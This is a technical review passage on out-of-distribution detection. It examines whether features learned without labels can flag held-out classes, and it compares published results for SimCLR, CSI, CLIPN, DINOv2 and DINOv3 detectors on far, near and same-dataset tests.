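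3. One can generate such lists from 2K independent standard Gaussians by squaring them, adding the squares in pairs and dividing each sum by the total.

Gaussian features are therefore a convenient stand-in for an unknown task, but the derivation does not show that training removes surplus information. Domb writes the information as I(x; z) = H(z) − H(z | x). SIGReg holds H(z) roughly constant, so the information can fall only if H(z | x) rises. That requires an encoder whose output varies for the same image, unlike an ordinary frozen encoder. The Gaussian version also allows K ln 2π nats of information that does not help prediction, or about 26.5 bits for ten classes.

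Domb's experiments show compression under much more favourable conditions. One used 20 inputs in ten pairs, with the same label probabilities within each pair. A noisy encoder with an explicit bottleneck loss kept close to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 of the 4.3 available bits, dropping the bit that distinguishes the two inputs in a pair. None of the four experiments used self-supervised training.

Even if contrastive training did compress fully, it would compress a different vector from the z in the theorem. In SimCLR and many similar methods, a small extra network called the projection head converts z into the vector u that enters the loss. Engineers usually discard the head after pretraining and use z. By the data processing inequality, I(x; u) ≤ I(x; z), so z may contain information that u lacks. For example, suppose the head computes weighted sums of the features and gives an expression feature zero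 weight. Changing that feature then has no effect on the loss, so the loss pushes the network neither to remove it from z nor to preserve it, though weight decay may gradually shrink it.

### Faint information can be enough to defeat a detector

Little evidence supports the premise that training erases everything the pretext task does not need. But detection is poor even without complete erasure if the directions that carry the label are weak compared with the rest.

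Suppose a representation has 50 features with a standard deviation of 1 and one expression feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, all independent Gaussians with mean 0. An unknown expression shifts the last feature by 0.2, which is two of its standard deviations, and changes nothing else. These are the approximate AUROCs:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Expression feature alone | 92% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 61% |
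| Mahalanobis distance with 0.1 added to every variance | 51% |
| Ordinary distance from the mean | 50% |

Multiplying the expression feature by ten would undo its faintness, so z contains exactly as much information about expression as it would if all 51 features had equal variance. Ordinary distance fails because it adds up unscaled differences, and a shift of 0.2 is tiny next to the variation in the other features. A nearest-neighbour score has the same weakness. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for scale, but the other 50 features still add random variation, as in the earlier 512-feature example. The constant that stabilises its covariance matrix can also cancel most of the correction if it is large compared with the faint feature's variance.

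This weaker premise does not require the pretext task to be independent of the labels, and predicts that a probe trained on the frozen features should succeed where distance scores fail. It also makes the gap in Corollary 3.3 less important in practice. A network may respond to an expression it has never seen, but a distance score will still miss the expression if the response is small compared with the usual effects of hair, pose and lighting.

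## Testing detectors on other datasets and on held-out classes

The first detectors trained without labels did very well in published tests and sometimes beat detectors trained with labels, even though detection should suffer if pretraining loses label information or retains it only weakly. Many of those tests took their out-of-distribution inputs from a different dataset. Performance fell sharply when Yang and colleagues instead held out some classes of the same dataset.

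### Early detectors trained without labels

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, turned rotation prediction into a detector. They trained a network on a single class of CIFAR-10, such as cars. They rotated each photograph by one of four angles and shifted it by −8, 0 or 8 pixels vertically and horizontally, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 versions. The network predicted the rotation and both shifts. For a new image, the score is the sum of the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct answers over all 36 versions. A low score marks the image as unknown, because a network trained only on cars has not been trained to predict the rotation of, for example, a horse.

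This detector's AUROC averaged 90.1% over the ten classes. The supervised detector averaged 87.3%, even though its training set also included many other images as examples of outliers. The gap was much wider on 30 ImageNet classes, where this detector averaged 85.7% and the supervised one 56.1%.

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) adapts SimCLR, a contrastive learning method that treats all altered copies of an image as matches. CSI also rotates each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the network to keep the rotated versions apart from the original, as though they were different images. A second output predicts the rotation. The detection score combines the similarity between an input's features and those of the nearest known image with the length of the input's feature vector, which contrastive training tends to increase for known images. With unlabelled CIFAR-10 as the known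 data, CSI detected CIFAR-100 photographs with an AUROC of 89.2%, compared with 85.8% for a softmax baseline that had the same architecture but was trained with labels.

How the network used rotation greatly affected detection. When Tack and colleagues trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, plain SimCLR averaged 87.9%. Treating rotated copies as matches lowered this to 76.5%, while CSI raised it to 94.3%. On textures, which look much the same at any angle, using rotation made detection worse than plain SimCLR. Adding noise to the images worked better.

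CSI's features were no better than SimCLR's for ordinary classification. A linear classifier identified the class of 90.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs from CSI's features and 90.5% from SimCLR's. The comparison is imperfect because Tack and colleagues measured accuracy and detection on separately trained networks and used a different scoring rule for each method. But it suggests that two networks can differ a lot in detection even when class information is equally easy to read from their features.

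Sehwag and colleagues report that their method, SSD, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to SimCLR features, matched and sometimes beat detectors trained with labels in tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built the reconstruction detector described earlier, using a diffusion model to fill in masked parts of an image. The model removes noise in many small steps and should pull an unfamiliar image towards the known data. Liu and colleagues report competitive results on a broad range of datasets.

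### Unknown inputs from another dataset

Researchers call a test "far" when the unknown images differ from the known ones in both subject and style, as photographs differ from handwritten digits, and "near" when the two datasets resemble each other, as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do.

In both kinds of test, the images can differ in ways unrelated to the labels. For example, the facial-expression photographs are grayscale, while CIFAR-10 images are in colour. A score that measured only colour would separate the two collections almost perfectly without using expression.

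Such differences also suit distance scores, because they can affect many features at once. In the earlier example with 512 independent features, an unknown expression shifted one feature by two standard deviations, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.5%. Suppose instead that a change of dataset shifts 100 of the features by one standard deviation each:

1. The average score of the unknown images rises by 100 × 1² = 100, compared with 4 in the earlier example.
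2. Its variance is 1,024 + 100 × 4 × 1² = 1,424.
3. AUROC ≈ Φ(100 / √(1,024 + 1,424)) ≈ 98%.

The difference a detector relies on can even be an accident of image processing. Tack and colleagues found that LSUN, a popular test set of room and building photographs, contained artefacts from faulty resizing. When they resized the images correctly, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3%, and a plain rotation detector's fell from 89.2% to 77.7%.

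Irrelevant image properties can also mislead a detector. Tack and colleagues cite results for two generative models that estimate how probable an image is, both trained on CIFAR-10. When tested on photographs of house numbers, both had an AUROC of 8.3%, meaning they nearly always rated a house number as more probable than a CIFAR-10 photograph. Correcting the scores for each image's complexity raised the AUROCs to 92.9% and 95.0%.

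In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) separated changes of class from changes of style. Their known classes were the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. To change only the class, they chose 31,807 photographs from 637 other classes in the larger ImageNet collection, which was gathered by the same procedure. They excluded all living things, because the category tree is unreliable for them, and any class that overlaps with a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They spent 26 hours checking the remaining classes and images by hand. To change only the style, they used existing collections of sketches, artworks and corrupted photographs of the known classes.

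They tested nine scoring rules on 13 networks trained with ImageNet labels. Ideally, a photograph of an unknown class would score as more unusual than a sketch of a known class, but every rule tended to score the sketch as more unusual. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 26.3%, meaning that it rated the sketch as more unusual about 74% of the time. The maximum softmax probability came closest to chance, at 46.4%.

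Newer rules also lost their advantage when the known and unknown photographs shared a style. ASH-B, for example, beat the softmax baseline by 5.5 points when the unknown photographs came from a different source, but trailed it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD, where no rule beat the baseline by as much as one point.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then ran the detectors on five networks with random weights. These networks have not learned from any data, so no image should count as known or unknown, and the detectors should perform at chance. But the detectors flagged blurred photographs as unusual and rated noisy ones as familiar. They performed at about chance only on ImageNet-OOD.

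This study shows that a detector's success on another dataset is weak evidence that it can recognise a new class. All the trained networks in the study learned from labels, so it does not measure how strongly features learned without labels respond to style.

### Held-out classes of the same dataset

Yang and colleagues designed their "adjacent" test to remove the differences between datasets. They pick 25% of a dataset's classes at random, treat them as unknown and train on the rest, repeating each experiment three times with different random splits. Known and unknown images then come from the same source and can be almost identical apart from the class. The test follows from their label blindness theorem, which implies that an unrelated pretext task leaves the features blind to the labels no matter how the classes are divided.

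Besides facial expressions, they used two other collections. Stanford Cars has 16,185 photographs of 196 kinds of car, distinguished by make, model and year. Food-101 has 1,000 photographs of each of 101 dishes. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on images of 64 × 64 pixels, with SimCLR or rotation prediction as the pretext task, and a softmax baseline with labels. They also ran Liu and colleagues' diffusion method. These are the AUROCs, with the variation over the three repeats:

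| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, trained with labels | 70.8 ± 0.3 | 69.2 ± 0.9 | 78.8 ± 1.2 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 55.0 ± 4.5 | 52.7 ± 0.7 | 64.4 ± 0.8 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 52.0 ± 4.2 | 52.5 ± 0.4 | 61.1 ± 2.8 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 46.6 ± 3.0 | 50.7 ± 1.9 | 50.7 ± 3.6 |
| Diffusion | 54.7 ± 4.6 | 53.8 ± 1.8 | 52.9 ± 2.2 |

Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the nearest-neighbour distance for rotation, or measuring the diffusion error pixel by pixel, changed these figures by at most about two points.

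The same kind of SimCLR detector did extremely well in far tests. With faces as the known data, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 99.7% against CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 52.0% against held-out expressions. Across all three known datasets, its AUROC against CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 ranged from 98.1% to 99.8%. A good far result is therefore almost no evidence that a detector can recognise held-out classes as unknown. Image quality may also have helped the detector in the far tests, since CIFAR photographs are only 32 pixels wide and look blurry when enlarged to 64.

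The label-free detectors failed to different degrees. SimCLR's 64.4% on food is well above chance, so its features must contain some information about which dishes are new. Rotation features were at chance on the same photographs, possibly because many people photograph plates from above, and such photographs, like aerial ones, have no natural top.

Held-out classes were also less of a problem when they looked very different from the known ones. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR with the Mahalanobis score reached 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the labelled baseline. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 70.2% and 78.3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the classes in these datasets overlap less and that SimCLR learns more of the relevant features. An aeroplane and a dog, for example, differ in shape, colour and background, and any of these can also help a network match two views of the same photograph.

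This may also explain the strong 2019 results of Hendrycks and colleagues. Their one-class tests already used held-out classes of the same dataset as the unknown images, but most of the classes were easy to tell apart by eye. A single known class also varies less than a mixture of classes, which makes an unknown image easier to detect. Performance ranged from 77.5% when aeroplanes were the known class to 96.9% when cars were.

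The adjacent results for rotation do not show how Hendrycks and colleagues' detector would have done on faces or food. That detector scores an image using the network's predictions for its 36 altered versions, while Yang and colleagues measured distances between the features of a rotation-trained network. They also left out CSI, which had beaten both SimCLR and the rotation detectors in the earlier tests.

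### A detector pretrained on captions

Yang and colleagues also tested CLIPN, a detector built on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions. CLIPN compares a photograph with the names of the known classes and can also judge that a name does not fit. It needs no training on the known photographs, but it isn't free of labels, because somebody has to supply the class names and the captions describe the images in words. These are its AUROCs under three scoring rules:

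| Scoring rule | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.7 ± 4.4 | 76.5 ± 1.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 |
| Compete to win | 47.0 ± 1.4 | 65.0 ± 5.1 | 70.9 ± 2.9 |
| Agree to differ | 44.2 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 4.3 | 84.9 ± 0.2 |

With its best rule, CLIPN beat the labelled baseline by about 12 points on cars and 6 on food. It trailed the baseline by about 12 points on faces.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the captions in CC3M, a collection of web images used to pretrain CLIPN. Many captions give the make and model of a car or the name of a dish, and their images resemble those in the test. But captions containing the word "angry" often belong to pictures without a human face, such as one of a clenched fist, so the word may do little to help CLIPN recognise an angry face.

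This is plausible, but the evidence consists of example images. Yang and colleagues neither measured how often captions describe facial expressions nor retrained the network with different captions. The face photographs are also small and grayscale, unlike most web images, and this difference could lower performance even if the captions were suitable.

The choice of rule mattered nearly as much as the choice of dataset. On cars, the best and worst rules differed by 16 points with the same network, so the weaker rules did not use all the available information. The rule that did best on cars and food did worst on faces, where it scored 44.2%, below chance. It tended to score held-out expressions as more familiar than known ones. Reversing the score would give 55.8%, so the rule's output was probably still related to the expression.

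CLIPN's results on cars also show that the photographs contain enough information to detect new car models fairly well, and that the labelled baseline missed much of it.

### What else could explain the gap

The near-chance results could mean either that the label information is absent or that the distance scores don't use it. Yang and colleagues did not train linear probes to check which.

The comparison with the labelled baseline has a related problem, because the detectors differ in both their features and their scoring rule. The labelled baseline uses the maximum softmax probability, while the SimCLR detectors use distances. The scoring rule alone can make a large difference. In Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's tests on ImageNet-OOD, labelled networks had an average AUROC of 79.8% with the maximum softmax probability, 64.8% with the Mahalanobis distance and 59.3% with the nearest-neighbour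 distance.

Switching to the Mahalanobis distance lowered performance by 15.0 points without any change to the networks. In the adjacent test, the gap between the labelled baseline and SimCLR with the Mahalanobis distance is 15.8 points on faces, 16.5 on cars and 14.4 on food. The networks and images are different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the scoring rule could account for much of this gap. Applying the same distances to the labelled ResNet-50's features would help to separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of labels.

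The training conditions also put the label-free networks at a disadvantage. Holding out a quarter of the car classes leaves about 6,100 training photographs, compared with about 1.3 million in ImageNet. At 64 × 64 pixels, a headlight or badge that distinguishes two model years may cover only a few pixels. Some label information may therefore be missing from the input images, and no pretext task could recover it.

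Three splits are also few. If one holds out two of the seven expressions, there are 21 possible pairs, and some are surely easier to detect than others. Taking the reported ± 4.5 for SimCLR on faces as a standard deviation over the splits, a 95% confidence interval for the mean is:

55.0 ± 4.30 × 4.5 / √3 ≈ 55.0 ± 11.2

The factor 4.30 is the usual multiplier for three observations. The interval runs from about 44% to 66%, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the detector is at chance or moderately useful. On food, the same calculation gives 62% to 66%, which confirms that SimCLR's features are informative there.

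The labelled baseline's advantage is more certain, but the baseline is also a weak detector. Its FPR95 was 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food, compared with about 95% for random guessing. A network trained on labels for the known classes does not necessarily learn the features that distinguish a new one. For example, a classifier that can tell the known expressions apart by the mouth alone may not learn to represent the wrinkled nose of a disgusted face.

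### The same scoring rule with and without labels

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, made a cleaner comparison. They trained similar contrastive networks with and without labels and tested both in the same ways. They also derived conditions under which labels should help most:

1. Represent every altered copy of every known image as a point in a network of links. Without labels, the strength of the link between two copies is the probability that both come from the same original.
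2. To add labels, strengthen the links between images of the same class.
3. Arrange the link strengths in a matrix and use its leading eigenvectors as features. Du and colleagues prove that a particular contrastive loss leads to the same features.
4. Give each unknown image features based on its links to the known images.
5. Compare how well a linear probe can separate known from unknown images in the two cases.

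They work with an upper bound on the probe's error and show how much labels reduce it. Under several assumptions, the reduction is at least proportional to:

[1 + O²(2N² − K²)] Q²

Here N is the number of known points. O measures how strongly the unknown images link to the known ones, K how strongly the known images link to one another without labels, and Q how strongly they link to the labelled classes. The first bracket grows with O, so labels should help most when unknown images resemble known ones.

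A small simulation with three known classes was consistent with this. When the unknown points had strong links to the known ones, labels reduced the probe's error from 9% to zero. When the links were weak, the error was zero with or without labels. The second result is partly a ceiling effect, because labels cannot improve on a perfect probe.

Du and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. They tried three detectors. The first was a linear probe trained on known images and 75% of the CIFAR-10 images, and tested on the rest. The second was a probe trained with 300,000 unrelated images as examples of the unknown. The third was the nearest-neighbour distance, which uses no unknown examples:

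| Detector | Features learned without labels | Features learned with labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 89.0% | 3.1 |
| Probe trained on unrelated images | about 55.4% | 67.7% | 12.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 58.6% | 74.3% | 15.7 |

The probe trained on CIFAR-10 shows that the label-free features contain a good deal of information about the difference between the datasets, in a form that a linear rule can use. The nearest-neighbour distance score mostly did not use this information, so its result alone could suggest that the features contain little of it. Unrelated out-of-distribution examples did not help the probe find it either, so the difficulty is knowing which direction in the feature space to use.

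Labels improved a probe that could learn this direction by only 3.1 points, but they improved the distance score by 15.7 points. For this pair of datasets, labels apparently mainly made existing information more prominent. Du and colleagues took these features from the projection head, so a probe on an earlier layer might have done better.

The same thing happened with unknown images that look very different from CIFAR-100. With label-free features, nearest-neighbour distance detected texture images with an AUROC of 61.7%, while a linear probe trained on textures reached 99.8%. Training the features with labels raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC to 81.1%. This large gain doesn't contradict the theory that labels matter mainly for unknown images similar to CIFAR-100, because the theory concerns the best linear probe, which was already almost perfect without labels.

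Training on labels can also make detection worse. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and photographs of house numbers as the unknown, the nearest-neighbour distance reached 93.9% on features learned without labels and 86.3% on features learned with them. The network trained without labels may have kept differences in image style that training on class labels made less prominent.

A probe trained to detect a held-out facial expression might do much worse than 85.9%, because it would have fewer differences to use. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are separate collections, so a probe can separate them by any systematic difference, including ones unrelated to class. Their classes also differ far more visibly than two expressions on the same face.

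## How far large pretrained models remove the limit

The networks that did poorly on held-out faces and cars were ResNet-50s trained from scratch on small datasets. Features are now available from models pretrained on more than a billion unlabelled images. In May 2026, Barkley and colleagues reported tests in which unknown inputs could often be detected well from such features without labels or retraining. This is the strongest evidence against a general limit. Held-out classes of a narrow dataset still seem hard to detect, but the published tests on them used an older and much smaller model.

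### A global and a local detector

Barkley and colleagues tested 59 pairings of pretrained models and detection tasks, 51 for images and eight for text. They kept every model frozen and, without using labels, fitted two detectors to the features of known inputs.

The label-free Mahalanobis distance detector describes all the known features with a single mean and covariance, so it can miss gaps within the known data. If the known features form two separate groups, a point midway between them lies close to the overall mean and gets a low outlier score.

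The other detector, ReSCOPED, examines the known data around each point:

1. Add noise to the features of known inputs and train a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, to remove it. In doing so the model learns s(z), the direction and rate at which the log density of the known features rises fastest at z.
2. For a new input, compute T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z). The curvature κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z)) measures how quickly that slope changes around z.
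3. Estimate how common each value of T is among known inputs, and flag inputs whose value is rare.

For 512 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = 512, so T = ‖z‖²/512. T is close to 1 for known inputs, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. It is larger for inputs far from the mean. An input exactly at the mean has T = 0, which is also rare among known inputs, even though the density is highest there.

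In this special case, T equals the Mahalanobis score divided by 512, so ReSCOPED would be no better than the Mahalanobis detector at finding a single shifted feature among 511 irrelevant ones. The two detectors differ when the known features form clusters or other irregular shapes.

### Better detection with larger models

The main image models in these tests are vision transformers introduced by Siméoni, Vo and colleagues in *DINOv3* (2025). Their pretraining still relies heavily on matching views, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a slowly changing teacher network for other crops of the same image. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), the pretraining data were 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, and the smaller models learned to imitate one with 7 billion parameters. The base model (B) has 86 million parameters and the large one (L) has 307 million.

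These are the AUROCs for the small (S), base and large models:

| Known and unknown data | Detector | S | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ReSCOPED | 86.4% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | ReSCOPED | 61.7% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | Mahalanobis | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
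| ImageNet-200, NINCO | ReSCOPED | 61.2% | 83.8% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet-200 tests are harder. The known data are 200 ImageNet classes, and SSB-hard takes its unknown classes from the larger ImageNet collection, so differences between data sources explain less of the result than with most pairs of datasets.

As the model grew, the average gap between the detectors on ImageNet-200 shrank from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then to 0.5. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less once the features are good enough. But they compared only two label-free scores, and both could miss the same information.

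Newer generations of models did not always improve detection. With the Mahalanobis distance and base-sized models, the average score over nine image tasks rose from 96.1% for the original DINO to 97.5% for DINOv2 and 99.0% for DINOv3. Nearly all of the gain came from distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the score fell from 95.2% for DINOv2 to 92.3% for DINOv3.

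For text, Barkley and colleagues averaged the features of all the words in an input. In CLINC150, the known inputs are requests a digital assistant can handle, and the unknown inputs are requests it can't. In the SST test, the known inputs are film reviews, and the unknown inputs are texts from other collections.

| Language model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
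|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

Scale helped on CLINC150, where the known and unknown requests are similar in style. There, the largest Qwen3 model beat the best fine-tuned BERT, which scored 82.1%. On SST, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better with BERT than with any Qwen3 model, and a fine-tuned BERT did better still, at 98.1%. The gap between detectors narrowed on SST mainly because ReSCOPED improved.

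### The earlier case for fine-tuning

Five years earlier, the evidence favoured training on labels. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took large pretrained transformers, fine-tuned them to classify CIFAR-100, and used CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. The best previous AUROC on this pair was about 85%. The table compares their results, which use a Mahalanobis distance with a mean for each class, with ReSCOPED's result on frozen DINOv3 features:

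| Network | Labels in pretraining | Labels in fine-tuning | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | Yes | 95.5% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned more briefly | Yes | Yes | 93.1% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | No | Yes | 88.8% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | No | Not fine-tuned | 94.3% |

The briefly fine-tuned network and the DINO network classified CIFAR-100 about equally well, so in 2021 pretraining with labels still improved detection by about four points at equal accuracy. The frozen DINOv3 model beats the fine-tuned DINO network without using any labels and comes within about two points of the best fine-tuned model, a hybrid that scored 96.2%. DINOv3 is also larger and was trained on far more images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Du and colleagues' small label-free network had reached only 58.6% on the same pair of datasets with a nearest-neighbour distance.

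Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves and scored about 96%. Some of the apparent errors came from the dataset, such as an image of a kangaroo that CIFAR-10 labels as a deer.

Their results already suggested that the frozen features contained much of the information needed to tell known images from unknown ones. They trained a linear classifier on frozen features from a transformer pretrained with labels, adding up to 100 examples of each unknown class to the known data. The AUROC was 88.7% with one example per class, 95.7% with ten and 97.7% with 100. When they fine-tuned the transformer first, the AUROC rose to between 98.7% and 99.7%, so fine-tuning made the difference easier to find but was not its only source.

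Fine-tuning can even make detection worse. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested DINOv2 with ImageNet as the known data and collections of wildlife, scenes and textures as the unknown data. The frozen features already performed well, and fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered performance on three of the four unknown sets.

### Frozen features on held-out classes

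Results are much weaker when the known and unknown classes share one narrow domain. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues applied a nearest-neighbour distance to frozen features from the smallest DINOv2 model, ViT-S/14. They held out a random third of the classes in each dataset and repeated this five times. Across ten single-domain datasets, the average AUROC was 99.6% against images from other domains but 65.1% against held-out classes. FPR95, here the share of known images wrongly flagged, was 0.9% against other domains and 79.7% against held-out classes.

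The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table sets the frozen features beside a softmax baseline on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with labels:

| Dataset | Frozen DINOv2, held-out classes | Labelled baseline, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plant leaf diseases | 81.4% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| Satellite images | 73.4% | 89.3% |
| Colon tissue | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Food | 67.5% | 66.4% |
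| Waste | 62.4% | 76.9% |
| Kidney tissue | 58.7% | 64.2% |
| Yoga poses | 57.8% | 71.8% |
| Butterflies | 53.0% | 86.3% |
| Playing cards | 52.8% | 73.7% |

(The ten figures for DINOv2 average 65.8%. The published 65.1% matches the average when an eleventh dataset, of rocks, is included.)

Labels helped a lot on butterflies but not at all on clothing or food. The frozen features were better than chance on most datasets, but few results would be good enough for a safety check.

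*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, March 2026) found the same pattern with a Mahalanobis distance on the same DINOv2 model. Over eight datasets, FPR95 was 1.09% for other domains and 81.21% for held-out classes, with AUROCs of 99.63% and 62.31%. The study is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same research group and all eight datasets also appear in the earlier study. It does show that the weakness is not specific to nearest-neighbour distances, and that it persists even when the score uses labels to compute a mean for each known class.

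### Why the results differ

Model size could account for much of the difference. Barkley and colleagues' best results come from DINOv3-L, while both studies of held-out classes used the smallest DINOv2. On ImageNet-200, the small DINOv3 model averaged 70.7% with the Mahalanobis distance and 61.4% with ReSCOPED, close to the 62% to 65% on held-out classes. The large model scored 18 and 27 points higher, respectively. A large model might bring a similar gain on tissue slides or yoga poses, but none of these studies tested one.

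The classes in Barkley and colleagues' image tests also differ more visibly than playing cards do. ImageNet and CIFAR classes range from animals to vehicles, and an unknown class usually differs from the known ones in shape, texture and background. Two playing cards may differ only in a few printed marks, and distance scores easily miss a difference that affects few features.

Yang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models struggle on held-out classes when the pretraining data come from a very different domain, but the evidence is mixed. DINOv2's pretraining data included web images chosen for their similarity to images in Food-101, yet its AUROC was lower on held-out dishes than on held-out kinds of colon tissue or land use. *DINO Soars* (2026) notes that a DINOv3 model trained on ordinary photographs beat specialised models on a benchmark of satellite images, and that a DINOv3 model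 trained on satellite images did worse.

The content of the pretraining data still matters. *DINOv2* (2023) compared networks pretrained for the same number of steps on either 142 million curated images or 142 million uncurated ones. A linear classifier identified species in the iNaturalist 2018 collection with 82.3% accuracy when pretraining used the curated images and 68.0% when it used the uncurated ones.

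Another experiment in the same paper removed every image of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes from a larger ImageNet pretraining set. Accuracy on those classes fell only from 85.9% to 85.3%. A network can therefore represent classes absent from its pretraining data, provided that the data include enough related ones. One worry about large pretrained models is that the "unknown" classes in these tests were often in the pretraining data, since a collection of a billion images probably contains dogs, trucks and most dishes. The ImageNet result eases this worry by suggesting that the features could still be useful for a new class, although it measures classification with labels, not detection.

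### Information in the features that the distances miss

In DINOv2's own results, a linear classifier trained on frozen features from the base-sized model correctly identified 92.8% of food photographs among 101 dishes. For food, this contradicts the explanation in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, which attributes the poor results on held-out classes to self-supervised features having no structure that distinguishes classes.

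That figure sets a minimum for how well the same features can separate known dishes from held-out ones:

1. Hold out 34 of the 101 dishes, and flag a photograph whenever the classifier names one of them.
2. The flag can be wrong only if the classifier names the wrong dish, which happens for 7.2% of photographs.
3. AUROC is lowest if every error falls on a held-out dish that the classifier mistakes for a known one. Held-out dishes make up 33.7% of the photographs, so the detector then misses 7.2/33.7 ≈ 21% of them and never flags a known dish.
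4. AUROC is (79% + 100%) / 2 ≈ 89%.

The nearest-neighbour distance reached 67.5% with the small model. That model's accuracy would have to be below about 78% for this minimum to fall to 67.5%, but on ImageNet it trails the base model by only 3.4 points. Most of the shortfall on food therefore probably comes from information that the distance score ignores. The classifier isn't a usable detector, because it needed labelled photographs of the "unknown" dishes.

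The butterfly results suggest a more mundane problem. The dataset has 2,786 images of 75 species, or about 37 per species, while the detector measures an image's distance to its kth nearest neighbour, with k at least 50. Even if every species formed a perfectly tight cluster, the 50th neighbour of a known butterfly would usually belong to another species, just as it does for an unknown one. A smaller k might detect unknown species much better.

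Fort and colleagues' experiments on DNA give similar evidence from a single domain, with features learned without labels. The known data were DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unknown fragments came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer to predict masked letters in unlabelled fragments. They then trained a small nonlinear classifier on the frozen features, using the labels of the known classes and 100 labelled fragments of each unknown class, and it reached an AUROC of 82.2%. Fine-tuning the transformer on the known classes and scoring fragments by Mahalanobis distance, with no unknown examples, gave an AUROC of 77.5%.

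Large pretrained models can sometimes detect unknown classes well if they are given the names of those classes. Fort and colleagues tested this with CLIP, which matches images with captions, using CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones. With only the names of the known classes, the AUROC was 69.5%. Adding the names of the unknown classes raised it to 94.7%, without retraining the network or giving it example images of those classes.

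The best score depends on the features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on convolutional networks and fine-tuned transformers. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the unknown data resembled the known data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the two grew less alike. On the transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the known data.

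They then measured the geometry of each network's features, such as how tightly each class clusters and how evenly the class centres are spread. These measurements correlated with the ranking of the scores, at 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the type of training. A predictor based on these measurements, fitted to one convolutional architecture and used to choose scores for another, reduced the performance lost to wrong choices by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score.

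All of these networks learned from labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about frozen self-supervised features. The results still show that judging a representation by one or two distances is risky. They are also consistent with the convergence that Barkley and colleagues report, because rankings can change even when the gaps between scores are small.

### The comparison that is missing

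Researchers could measure how much of the limit remains by testing the small, base and large DINOv3 models on the same held-out classes with several label-free scores. They would also need to train linear and nonlinear probes on labelled examples of those classes. No one appears to have published such a study, though two recent papers cover parts of it.

*Evaluating 2D and 3D-Aware Vision Foundation Models for Vehicle Attribute Recognition* (2026) trained linear probes on frozen DINOv3 features of vehicles. The probes reached 97.7% for vehicle type and over 93% for make and model. Fine distinctions within one domain are therefore easy to read from these features, but the study did not test whether a detector could recognise a new vehicle model as unknown.

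*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) tested out-of-distribution detection with linear probes on a frozen DINOv3 model. The probes learned only the known classes, and the unknown images came from widely used datasets of CIFAR photographs and house numbers.

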